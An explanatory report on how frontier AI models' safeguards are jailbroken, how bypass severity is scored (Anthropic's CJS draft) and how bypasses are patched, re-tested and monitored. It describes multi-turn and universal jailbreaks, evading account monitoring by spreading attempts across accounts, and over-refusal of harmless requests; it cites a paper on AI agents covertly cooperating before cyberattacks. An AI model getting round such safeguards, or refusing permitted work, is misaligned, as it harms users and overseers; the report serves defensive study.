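| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look equally strong against single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5. Amazon's three Nova models, however, resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts, and multi-turn attacks succeeded against one of them only 7.89% of the time, the lowest rate among all 15 models. The two tests evidently measure different things, so a buyer who saw only the single-prompt scores could choose the wrong model.

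These figures are weak evidence about how hard restricted models are to bypass. Conley and Chang tested models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced, without the filters and instructions used in finished products. Their tests also covered general harms, and the single-prompt failures clustered in hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, which developers guard much less heavily than biological weapons.

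Two months later Cisco's researchers turned to biology. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the results from the Wall Street Journal. The researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The finding is serious if the answers would have helped someone make a weapon, but "information about biological weapons" could mean anything from history to laboratory instructions, so it is unclear whether the answers amounted to a bypass.

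The headline of Constantin's article also gives a success rate of 88%. That figure probably comes from Conley and Chang's May study of general harms, not from the biology tests. The highest success rate in that study was 88.30%, which Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* attributes to Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Constantin names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini but not Grok, so 88% is not a reliable estimate of the chance of getting help with a biological weapon from those three chatbots.

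### Why the studies disagree

| Test | System attacked | Attacker | What the test counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, up to late 2025 | Models with their developers' safeguards | Experts working for minutes or hours | Time to find a universal jailbreak |
| Timm and colleagues, July 2026 | Hosted models, chat only | Fixed scripts | Attacks that succeed on 75% of a domain's requests |
| Trajectory Labs, September 2026 | Fable 5.1 with its classifiers | Human testers over about 74 hours | Working exploits and universal jailbreaks |
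| OpenAI, September 2026 | Models without their classifiers | A set of cyber jailbreak tests | Requests the model refuses |
| Conley and Chang, May 2026 | Older models without product filters | Single prompts and adaptive conversations | Share of attacks that succeed |

Testers who define success differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same model behaviour. Suppose one technique gets harmful answers to 60% of biology requests. Under Conley and Chang's method, its success rate would be 60%. Under FAR.AI's, it would not count as a universal jailbreak, because it falls short of the 75% threshold. AISI's experts would probably treat it as a promising start and keep refining it.

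Testers also differ over whose rules decide what counts as a bypass. Anthropic's review of Trajectory Labs' sessions shows whether the classifiers followed the policy. An attacker would care only about getting a usable exploit, which happened in four of those sessions. Counting usable exploits shows whether the policy prevents harm. Developers should publish both measures.

How hard a model is to bypass can depend more on the kind of harm than on the developer. AISI found that bypassing a single model's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harms, a larger gap than it found between developers. A test that averages many kinds of harm will mostly reflect the categories that developers guard lightly, so its result can look alarming even if the biology safeguards are strong. If a company publishes results only for the domains in which it has invested most,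 they can look reassuring even if its other safeguards are weak.

Product settings are easy to overlook because two versions with very different safeguards may share a name. The success rate of longer attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was almost 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on. SecureBio's results for the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra depended almost entirely on whether the classifiers were on. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without the exact version, its settings and the active safeguards.

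Differences in attackers' effort probably explain most of the apparent conflict between AISI and FAR.AI. FAR.AI's scripts do what an attacker would do by collecting public techniques and trying them in bulk, and its zeros are good evidence that this approach rarely works on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's experts study how a particular system responds and devise new attacks, and they have eventually succeeded every time. FAR.AI's test is more relevant for a developer worried about a lone amateur. Against a well-funded group that can spend weeks on a single model, it is safer to assume that the group will find a bypass, so it matters how quickly the developer notices.

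## How is the severity of a bypass judged?

When a developer learns of a bypass, it has to decide how urgently to respond and whether to warn a government. Knowing that someone has "jailbroken" the model doesn't help much, because the word applies to almost any model: AISI has broken every one it has tested. The word also covers both a trick that gets one harmless but blocked question answered and a technique that unlocks help with most of the steps toward a weapon.

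In June 2026 a disputed bypass report led to US export controls on Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline. When Anthropic announced the model's return, it pointed out that developers had no agreed standard for which bypasses to deal with first, and governments had none for when to act. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares this to a problem the software industry faced about two decades ago. Software will always have flaws, so the industry developed the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of each flaw from 0 to 10 to help people compare them.

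### Four scores, five levels

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale for bypasses, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores each bypass on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the bypass take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
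| Breadth | On how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack does the technique work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

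Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A bypass scores higher on capability gain if its output would help an expert hacker as well as a beginner. One that produces expert-level exploits only after days of expert prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease.

The quality of the output also matters. If a bypass produces 20 supposed exploits and only one works, the attacker still needs expertise to pick out the right one, so Anthropic rates the capability gain lower.

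The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each level were five times as serious as the one below, a CJS-4 bypass would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1 bypass.

The factors behind real harm tend to multiply. For example, a technique that is twice as useful and reaches twice as many attackers could do about four times the damage. Adding the scores reflects this if each extra point on an axis stands for a several-fold increase, because adding on a logarithmic scale is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. However, Anthropic describes only the final levels as "logarithmic in spirit", so the sum is best treated as a rough guide.

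If the capability gain is zero, the assessor skips the addition and rates the bypass CJS-0. Without this rule, a well-known, effortless trick that gave attackers nothing new could get a high total from the other three axes.

The provisional level is also a minimum. An assessor may use judgement to raise it but not to lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to do so:

- The model has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
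- The developer has no way to fix the weakness soon.
- The bypass combines with other unfixed ones to create a materially worse risk.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record their activity. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered the flaw in November 2021. Log4j's maintainers released a patch that December. The flaw has the maximum CVSS score of 10.

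The severity of a bypass depends partly on what attackers could do without it. Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical bypass that gets an AI model to find the Log4Shell flaw. Two versions of the example are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find the flaw. The bypass therefore gives an attacker something very valuable and receives a more severe rating. In the third version, set today, Log4Shell is public and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the bypass is rated CJS-0, even though the model's output is essentially the same.

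Log4Shell's CVSS score is still 10 because a server running an unpatched version of Log4j remains just as vulnerable. The CJS rating is zero because it measures only what the bypass adds, and an attacker would not need an AI model to find Log4Shell.

A CJS rating needs a date because it can fall without anyone fixing the bypass. It can also mislead if the assessor judges a technique by a single output. Suppose a researcher reports a bypass today and demonstrates it safely with Log4Shell. The demonstration gives an attacker nothing new, but the same technique might also get the model to find flaws that no scanner detects. Before rating the bypass CJS-0, the assessor should try it on harder problems.

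### Comparing the output with weaker models

To measure capability gain in a real case, a developer can give the same task to less capable models that the public already uses. Anthropic did this with the June report, in which researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same ones. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable than Fable.

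Anthropic concluded that this was a minor bypass, which had reached into Fable's safety margin but exposed no ability unique to the model. That conclusion is reasonable if its test was fair, but the announcement does not describe how Anthropic prompted the weaker models or how many attempts they needed. The prompts matter because a model told which part of a program contains a flaw has a much easier job than one that has to search the whole program.

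Success rates matter too. Suppose the restricted model finds a flaw in nine out of ten attempts and a weaker model finds it in one out of 50. Both can find it, but an attacker would need about 45 times as many attempts with the weaker model and would have to recognise the correct answer among many wrong ones. A convincing comparison would give every model the same starting material and report successes, false alarms and cost.

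It is harder to decide what belongs in the baseline, the set of tools attackers are assumed to have already. Each new public model raises the baseline, so the measured gain from an old bypass falls even if nobody improves the safeguards. In its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from a common industry approach.

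It is also unclear whether the baseline should include other models whose safeguards an attacker could bypass. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* showed how cheaply an attacker could break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If bypassed models count as widely available tools, the least protected model lowers the severity rating of bypasses of every other model. If three equally capable models each had a serious bypass, each developer could rate its own as CJS-0 by pointing to the other two. Anthropic includes "other, weaker AI models" among existing tools but does not say whether it assumes their safeguards are intact.

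A moving baseline is still right for some decisions. If any attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, blocking it on one model stops few attacks and hinders defenders. Better public tools also help defenders find and patch the flaws. But a government that wants to know how much help attackers can get from all models combined also needs an absolute measure. Developers could supply both measures by describing what the bypass unlocked and publishing a dated list of the tools in the baseline. They should also leave bypassed models out of the baseline, so that a bypass isn't judged less severe because another company's safeguards are weak.

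### Does a bypassed model perform worse?

A bypass is less useful to an attacker if it damages the model's performance. Some techniques make a request so complicated that the model has trouble with the task itself, and researchers call the resulting loss of performance the "jailbreak tax". Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured this tax on five Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They applied 28 bypasses, most of them from bounty participants and expert red-teamers, and gave the models five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly on biology. For each bypass and question set, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

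The loss was much smaller for the most capable model. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it used its maximum reasoning effort. Even with a bypass applied, Opus 4.6 scored higher on average on every question set than Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

Such a difference can decide whether a bypass gives an attacker any capability gain. Suppose a restricted model can complete 80% of a set of tasks and the best freely available model can complete 60%. If a bypass lowers the restricted model's performance by 33.1%, it completes 80% × 0.669 ≈ 54% of the tasks, and the attacker would do better with the freely available model. If the bypass lowers performance by only 7.7%, the restricted model completes about 74%, and the attacker gains from using it.

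The loss also depends on the type of task. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, where a model works through many steps, some of the bypasses reduced performance by an average of 40%. The test used a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. In the example above, a 40% loss would leave the restricted model at 48%, below the free one. Bypasses may therefore be less useful for long hacking operations than the multiple-choice results suggest, but one preliminary test is weak evidence.

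The questions were also harmless, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the loss would be similar for dangerous ones. Most of the 28 bypasses no longer defeat Anthropic's classifiers, so the average loss is a poor guide to the loss from the few that might. At least one bypass in the study evaded the deployed classifiers in 92% or more of tests on harmful biology requests, yet lowered each of the three protected models' scores by less than 5%.

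Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on a loss of capability when they argue that a model is safe to release. That advice seems sound, especially since current models are more capable than Opus 4.6. An assessor could still rate the capability gain from a particular bypass lower, but only after measuring the loss on that model and kind of task.

### Who does the scoring, and what the score leaves out

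A developer has an interest in a low score, because a severe bypass may force it to restrict or withdraw a product. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies whose models it covers will raise the same doubts as a scoring system run by software vendors. The rule against lowering a score helps only a little, because it applies after the assessor has scored the axes. Suppose a technique is public, easy to use and effective on many tasks. If the developer scores its capability gain as zero, the bypass is CJS-0, but an outsider who scores the gain as one would add the high scores from the other three axes.

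However, the developer also has the best evidence, because its own testers have the most access to the system. A sensible arrangement would be for the developer to propose a score and for an outside body with access to the same evidence, such as AISI or its American counterpart CAISI, to confirm or dispute it. Publishing the criteria makes this easier, because the two sides can identify which axis they disagree on.

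Several minor findings can also add up to a serious one. If a harmful task has three stages and three bypasses each unlock one of them, each bypass could get a low score for breadth even though together they cover the whole task. Anthropic allows an assessor to raise the level in this situation, but somebody has to notice the connection first. With 20 unfixed findings there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, too many to test by hand. Anthropic also leaves it unclear whether an assessor can raise a finding whose scoring stopped at zero. It would be safer to allow this, since a finding that is harmless alone may still complete a larger attack.

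Some combinations will involve models from different companies. Since March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members have had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, and the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the examples. Companies can use this agreement to spot such combinations if they share minor findings as well as alarming ones.

None of the four CJS axes records whether attackers are already using a bypass, although Anthropic's own example of the most severe class is one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. The history of CVSS suggests that this omission is a weakness. CVSS scores do not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system, and Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random.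 The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based patching rules with a decision framework that takes more of this context into account. Active use should be an explicit reason to raise the severity level.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a severity scale should also reflect what the model can reach, because the same technique poses very different risks in a customer-service chatbot and in a model that can act on a company's live systems. The model's access matters most when an outsider hijacks somebody else's AI agent. CJS mainly concerns people who turn a model against other targets, and for them the model's hacking ability matters more than its connections to its owner's systems. But the tools a developer provides still affect how easily someone can turn an answer into an attack.

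### From a draft to a shared standard

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. An industry body's proposal is more likely to be widely adopted than one company's draft, but it doesn't make the ratings independent, because members still rate their own products. No government appears to have publicly adopted either scale.

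Resilient Cyber favours moving the work to an organisation with broader membership, preferably OWASP, a non-profit known for software security standards. OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System that covers many weaknesses besides jailbreaks. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founding members, so the industry would still have a say, alongside government agencies and universities.

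Governments have concentrated on rating models rather than bypasses. The White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities in the summer of 2026 but is not releasing it publicly, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A US policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), states that there is "no common measuring stick" for dangerous models. It calls for federal agencies to publish hazard levels, each with required safeguards, and for independent examiners to check that companies comply. These levels would complement a bypass scale, because a narrow bypass of a very dangerous model may deserve a faster response than a universal bypass of a weak one.

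### Biology has no comparable scale

CJS covers only cybersecurity. For biological and similar weapons, Anthropic has described the bypasses that worry it most, which it calls "highly effective universal jailbreaks". These are techniques that extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive information for most of the questions in a domain. This definition sets a single threshold with no other severity levels, so it provides little guidance on how to respond to a bypass that provides information about one important step.

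Other organisations publish numbers for biology, but these measure different things. 0DIN, which collects and rates weaknesses in AI models, has a Jailbreak Evaluation Framework that covers chemical and biological threats. Each part of the framework scores how much prohibited content a model outputs, from 0 to 100, and these scores feed into an overall score from 0 to 10 (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). A bypass that reproduced a long passage from a public textbook could therefore score well without giving an attacker anything new.

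Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attack breaks a model's biological safeguards, and it covers 54 models. The figure for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, is 6.2%. This figure doesn't measure severity, because a successful attack might yield anything from a vague hint to serious help.

A public scale based on capability gain would be much harder to build for biology than for cybersecurity. To justify a high score, an assessor would have to explain what the model supplied that public sources do not, which could show an attacker what to look for. Anthropic can discuss Log4Shell openly because a patch has existed for years, but biology has few examples that are as safe to discuss.

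The gain is also harder to measure in biology. A tester can run an exploit against a practice system and see within minutes whether it works, but nobody can responsibly build a biological weapon to check a model's instructions. Researchers have to rely on expert judgement or on harmless questions, as Zhu and colleagues did. The baseline is uncertain too, because success in a laboratory depends partly on practical skills that nobody has written down.

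The reasoning behind the Log4Shell example also works less well in biology. When a software flaw becomes widely known, attackers and defenders learn about it at the same time, and defenders can install the patch. If dangerous biological knowledge became widely available, a bypass that revealed it would score zero for capability gain, but the public would be in more danger than before. A biology scale would therefore need a separate measure of the harm the information could do, whatever its source.

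One workable compromise would be for the developer to publish a severity level for each biological bypass, keep the reasons confidential and have a government institute confirm the level. Outsiders would still have to take the reasoning on trust, so the institute would need to be free to disagree publicly with the developer.

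## How is a bypass patched and re-tested?

After someone reports a bypass, the developer reproduces it and rates its severity, which determines how quickly the developer has to act. The developer blocks the bypass temporarily, then works out which layer failed and retrains or redesigns it. Next, the developer measures how many harmless requests the new version blocks and repeats old attacks to check that earlier repairs still hold. Finally, outside testers try again, and the developer repeats the process for anything they find.

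### From a report to a temporary block

OpenAI outlined its procedure in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), released at the launch of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and run programs for its user. OpenAI's rapid remediation team learns of bypasses from social media, the company's biology bounty and the product's own traffic. The team may reproduce the bypass, confirm that the safeguards missed it, patch the automated systems, update the policy and safety tests, and decide whether the model needs retraining.

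Many reports don't need a repair. Before the launch, 16 testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety sent OpenAI 179 submissions, some of them complaints that the model was too cautious. Only 16 submissions exceeded the company's thresholds for biological risk, and OpenAI either patched these or decided that its policy allowed the content.

Sorting reports like this takes staff time, and AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the overheads could be significant, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They recommended making reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique ID. They also advised developers to deal with known weaknesses before inviting the public to look for more.

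Some reports never enter the cycle of patching and re-testing. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe this case in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* and suggest that companies may fear creating a record that could later help someone sue them. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, yet he finds that companies dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Both accounts come from people who report bypasses, but xAI's failure to answer a report as serious as Barton-Cooper's is hard to excuse.

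The same article praises Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5, which accepts reports without a non-disclosure agreement and lets researchers tell other affected companies. Those companies can then start their own repairs without waiting for Anthropic to finish.

Once a serious bypass is confirmed, a developer needs to block it immediately. It can add a filter that recognises the reported technique, make a classifier stricter, or switch off the affected feature. Taking the whole model offline, as happened with Fable 5 in June 2026, also stops the bypass, but it stops all legitimate use.

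Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested a very simple filter made of text patterns that a language model writes after seeing an attack. With one example of each type of attack, the filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types more than 15-fold. It did noticeably worse against altered versions of the attacks, so such a filter is useful as a temporary patch but poor as a permanent one.

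### Which layer failed?

The same harmful answer can result from a badly trained classifier, a gap in the policy, or a part of the product that no classifier monitors. Each cause needs a different repair, and someone who sees only the answer may not be able to tell which repair is needed.

OpenAI gave AISI much more information and access when the two tested its biology safeguards between May and August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. AISI's testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. OpenAI switched off individual safeguards so the testers could examine the others separately.

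AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The teams met roughly once a week. By the time ChatGPT Agent launched in July, AISI had found seven universal attacks over four rounds that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give AISI the updated system for further testing.

Over the period, AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, and others led it to change the product's engineering or how it enforced its policies. AISI had found configuration errors that let harmful content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Retraining would not have fixed those errors, because the content never reached the classifiers.

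### How a classifier differs from ordinary software

CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, was testing the same product for ordinary security flaws. It found two that, combined with an attack on the AI agent itself, could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Software engineers can often fix a flaw quickly because they can change just the faulty code. A classifier has no faulty line to correct, so the developer retrains it on examples of the bypass. Retraining changes how the classifier treats similar requests and sometimes unrelated ones.

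The repair is therefore partial, and Peng and colleagues measured how far it extends. They tested six known types of attack on three models, each guarded by a classifier that read incoming requests. For each type, they used a language model to generate 1,000 attacks in the style of one successful example, aimed at other harmful requests. They then retrained the classifier on these attacks and on harmless requests.

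Retraining reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same types by an average of 99.6%, and of altered versions by 93.6%. Of 1,000 attacks that would have succeeded before retraining, about 4 would still work if they used the original technique, and about 64 if they used an altered one.

The 93.6% figure is the more useful guide, since an attacker whose technique stops working will usually change it. It may still be optimistic, because the researchers chose the alterations in advance and didn't adapt them to the retrained classifier. The models were also much weaker than today's. But the experiment shows how useful a single good report can be. Generating more examples from it improved the repair dramatically, while using a more capable model to generate them helped only modestly.

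This result is relevant to a dispute between Google and its critics. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They can both be right, because a developer can quickly block most uses of one technique and still need years to make the model robust against unreported ones. The time needed for that broader robustness is a weak reason to refuse reports that would help developers block known techniques now.

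### When retraining is not enough

The output classifier in Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers did not have access to the user's request, so more training examples could not easily have helped it catch answers that were harmful because of what the user had asked.

If an expert could spot the harm from only the information the classifier receives, more training examples should help. Otherwise, the developer has to give the classifier more information, as Anthropic did with the exchange classifier.

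Cunningham and colleagues found that the classifier they already used to read requests could also judge whole exchanges, so they used it without special training for the new job. They set both the old and new systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations, so the new system's better results did not come simply from blocking more.

Testers found fewer serious weaknesses per query in the exchange classifier than in the older system, and they took longer to find the worst ones. Against the older system, they developed four techniques that got detailed answers to all eight test questions, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. They found only one such technique against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

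One success is too few to establish a typical time. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read answers than the older system did, which may explain some of the improvement. But the added context addresses the weakness the tests exposed, so it probably caused much of the gain.

A redesigned safeguard also has to be tested again, because the earlier results may no longer apply. When the researchers replaced the exchange classifier with a cascade that uses less compute, they ran another round of red teaming.

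### What else does the repair block?

A stricter classifier also blocks more harmless work, so every patch needs a second test on ordinary requests, preferably including difficult ones from legitimate users in the same field.

OpenAI accepted many false positives in ChatGPT Agent's biology monitor, saying it had put safety first even though the monitor would sometimes block safe uses. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations, the monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous ones, but only 64.7% of the conversations it flagged were dangerous. The share of flags that are mistaken could be quite different in ordinary traffic, because the test concentrated on borderline cases.

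The same trade-off appeared in GPT-6 Astra, whose safeguards SecureBio compared with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published the results:

| SecureBio's biology test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

The share of harmful requests that got through fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, but the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. When OpenAI tested Astra's biology refusals without the outer safeguards, the increase was smaller, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

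If a company published only the first row of the table, the change would look like a pure improvement. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model that resists jailbreaks better than earlier models. The company says some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A claim that a patch has made a model more robust means little without the false-positive rates before and after the patch.

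### Repeating old attacks

Retraining a classifier to stop one bypass can weaken its defence against another. Developers guard against this with regression tests, which repeat earlier attacks on each new version. By July 2025 OpenAI was testing its biology monitor on jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

OpenAI tested Astra with known jailbreaks, systematic variations on them and automated searches for new ones. It found no material regressions. On ExploitBench, the test based on known browser flaws, neither the previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor the variations produced a successful exploit.

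The searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. The regression tests had missed these weaknesses despite a perfect result. OpenAI added mitigations and is still testing them against new and adapted attacks.

The search was far larger than most outsiders could run. OpenAI estimates that one part of it used 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single GPU. That figure covers running Astra but not the models that attacked it. OpenAI's red-teamers could also see Astra's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, which made weaknesses easier for them to find than for an outside attacker.

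A fixed collection of old attacks can exaggerate progress. In one OpenAI test, Astra refused 97.3% of attacks seeking high-risk biological help, while Sol refused only 5.8%. But OpenAI had generated the attacks with models instructed to get past GPT models, and it says it expected the older models to score low because the prompts were designed to defeat them. The test therefore shows that Astra resists attacks that defeated Sol, but not how it would do against attacks designed for Astra.

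A model may also learn to recognise the attacks it was trained on without becoming much better at resisting others. OpenAI therefore took half its test prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data. Cunningham and colleagues took a similar precaution when they compared probes with classifiers, using about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never gone into classifier training. OpenAI's published rates combine results from the familiar and unfamiliar attackers, and separate figures would show more clearly how well the training generalises.

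### An old bypass that still worked

In May 2026, FAR.AI showed what can happen when an old bypass is left unfixed. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request made directly, including requests about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

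Struppek and colleagues then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged in every domain they tested and took about 15 minutes of effort. The bypassed model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The researchers concluded that any updates to the model's safeguards had failed to address a publicly known weakness.

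A basic regression test would have caught this. Either DeepSeek did not run one or it released the model despite the result, and FAR.AI's test cannot show which. Developers also have to include known bypasses in their tests, because this model refused every direct harmful request and would have passed a test made up only of those.

FAR.AI attacked the model through DeepSeek's hosted service, where DeepSeek could still add a classifier. For the copies that people download, testing before release is the company's last chance to fix a weakness.

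### Letting outsiders try again

A developer that tests its own patch may miss the same flaw it missed when writing it. For Astra, OpenAI brought in four private red-teaming organisations. Most of them probably knew its systems well, because the company tries to work with the same testers across several launches. They had "grey-box" access, meaning they could see some of the system's internal workings, in this case which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. This let them concentrate on likely weak points.

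None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to make the model give help that OpenAI's policies prohibit, and OpenAI then measured how much of the model's ability remained. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI set the criteria and has not said how many hours the testers spent.

Outsiders also need to test the version that the public will use. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a configuration issue in the deployed version prevented AISI from verifying how well the final safeguards held up.

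### Watching for people who are searching

Developers patch a bypass after somebody has found it, but they may be able to act earlier by looking for signs that someone is searching for one. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* introduced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. AISI warned that improving the classifiers might not be enough and recommended that developers also monitor patterns across many interactions.

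This works because a finished bypass may trigger no safeguards, but developing one usually triggers many. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless exchanges would block an ordinary user about once in 2,000 exchanges. If someone searching for a bypass had 20% of their attempts blocked, they would be blocked 400 times in the same number of exchanges. The monitor can detect this difference without interpreting any single attempt.

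AISI saw this effect in its work with OpenAI in 2025. Towards the end, finding a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI's testers, but it would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished.

OpenAI tested this part of the process separately with ChatGPT Agent. It sent two days of red-teaming traffic through its normal enforcement system, which queued every active tester for human review. Staff then banned the accounts. The test shows that the system can catch persistent attackers, though these testers had little reason to hide their activity.

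A careful attacker might spread the search for a bypass over many accounts so that none looks unusual. Developers therefore also need to compare blocked requests across accounts to find closely related attempts. Even that would miss someone who receives a finished bypass from another person. Patching complements monitoring because it can make a bypass useless even if monitoring didn't interrupt the search for it.

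Anthropic and OpenAI had both developed mitigations for AISI's attack before AISI published it, and were still testing their defences with AISI when it was published.

### Does repeated patching converge?

Patching converges if each round leaves fewer weaknesses and the remaining ones get steadily harder to find, but testers may instead keep finding new bypasses with about the same effort, however many the developer has already fixed.

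The 2025 biology work is the best evidence for convergence. AISI judged that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger over the months of testing, and attacks became harder to develop. AISI's view is more persuasive than a developer's assessment of its own patches because the institute had unusual access and no product to sell.

Cybersecurity looks less encouraging. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones. The fixes may have stopped those attacks without making new ones much harder to find.

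One possible reason for the difference is that developers can use a wider safety margin in biology than in cybersecurity, where more legitimate work resembles an attack. Astra may be an improvement in cybersecurity, since the four private organisations found no qualifying jailbreak, but they did not repeat AISI's tests under the same conditions.

New models and features also create new weaknesses. For example, a system might start with 20 weaknesses, and testers might find half of the remaining ones in each round. If the developer fixes all those found and adds no new ones, the number falls to ten, then five, and continues towards zero. If each update also introduces five new weaknesses, the number settles at ten, because each round removes five and the next update adds five. Patching still helps in the second case, because without it the number would keep growing.

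Developers could estimate how many bypasses remain undiscovered by having two teams test the same version separately. Suppose one team finds ten bypasses and the other finds eight, including four of the first team's ten. That suggests the second team found about 40% of all the bypasses, so the total is about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, which leaves about six. The true number could well be higher, because both teams tend to find the easiest bypasses. The teams would also have to agree on when two techniques are different enough to count separately.

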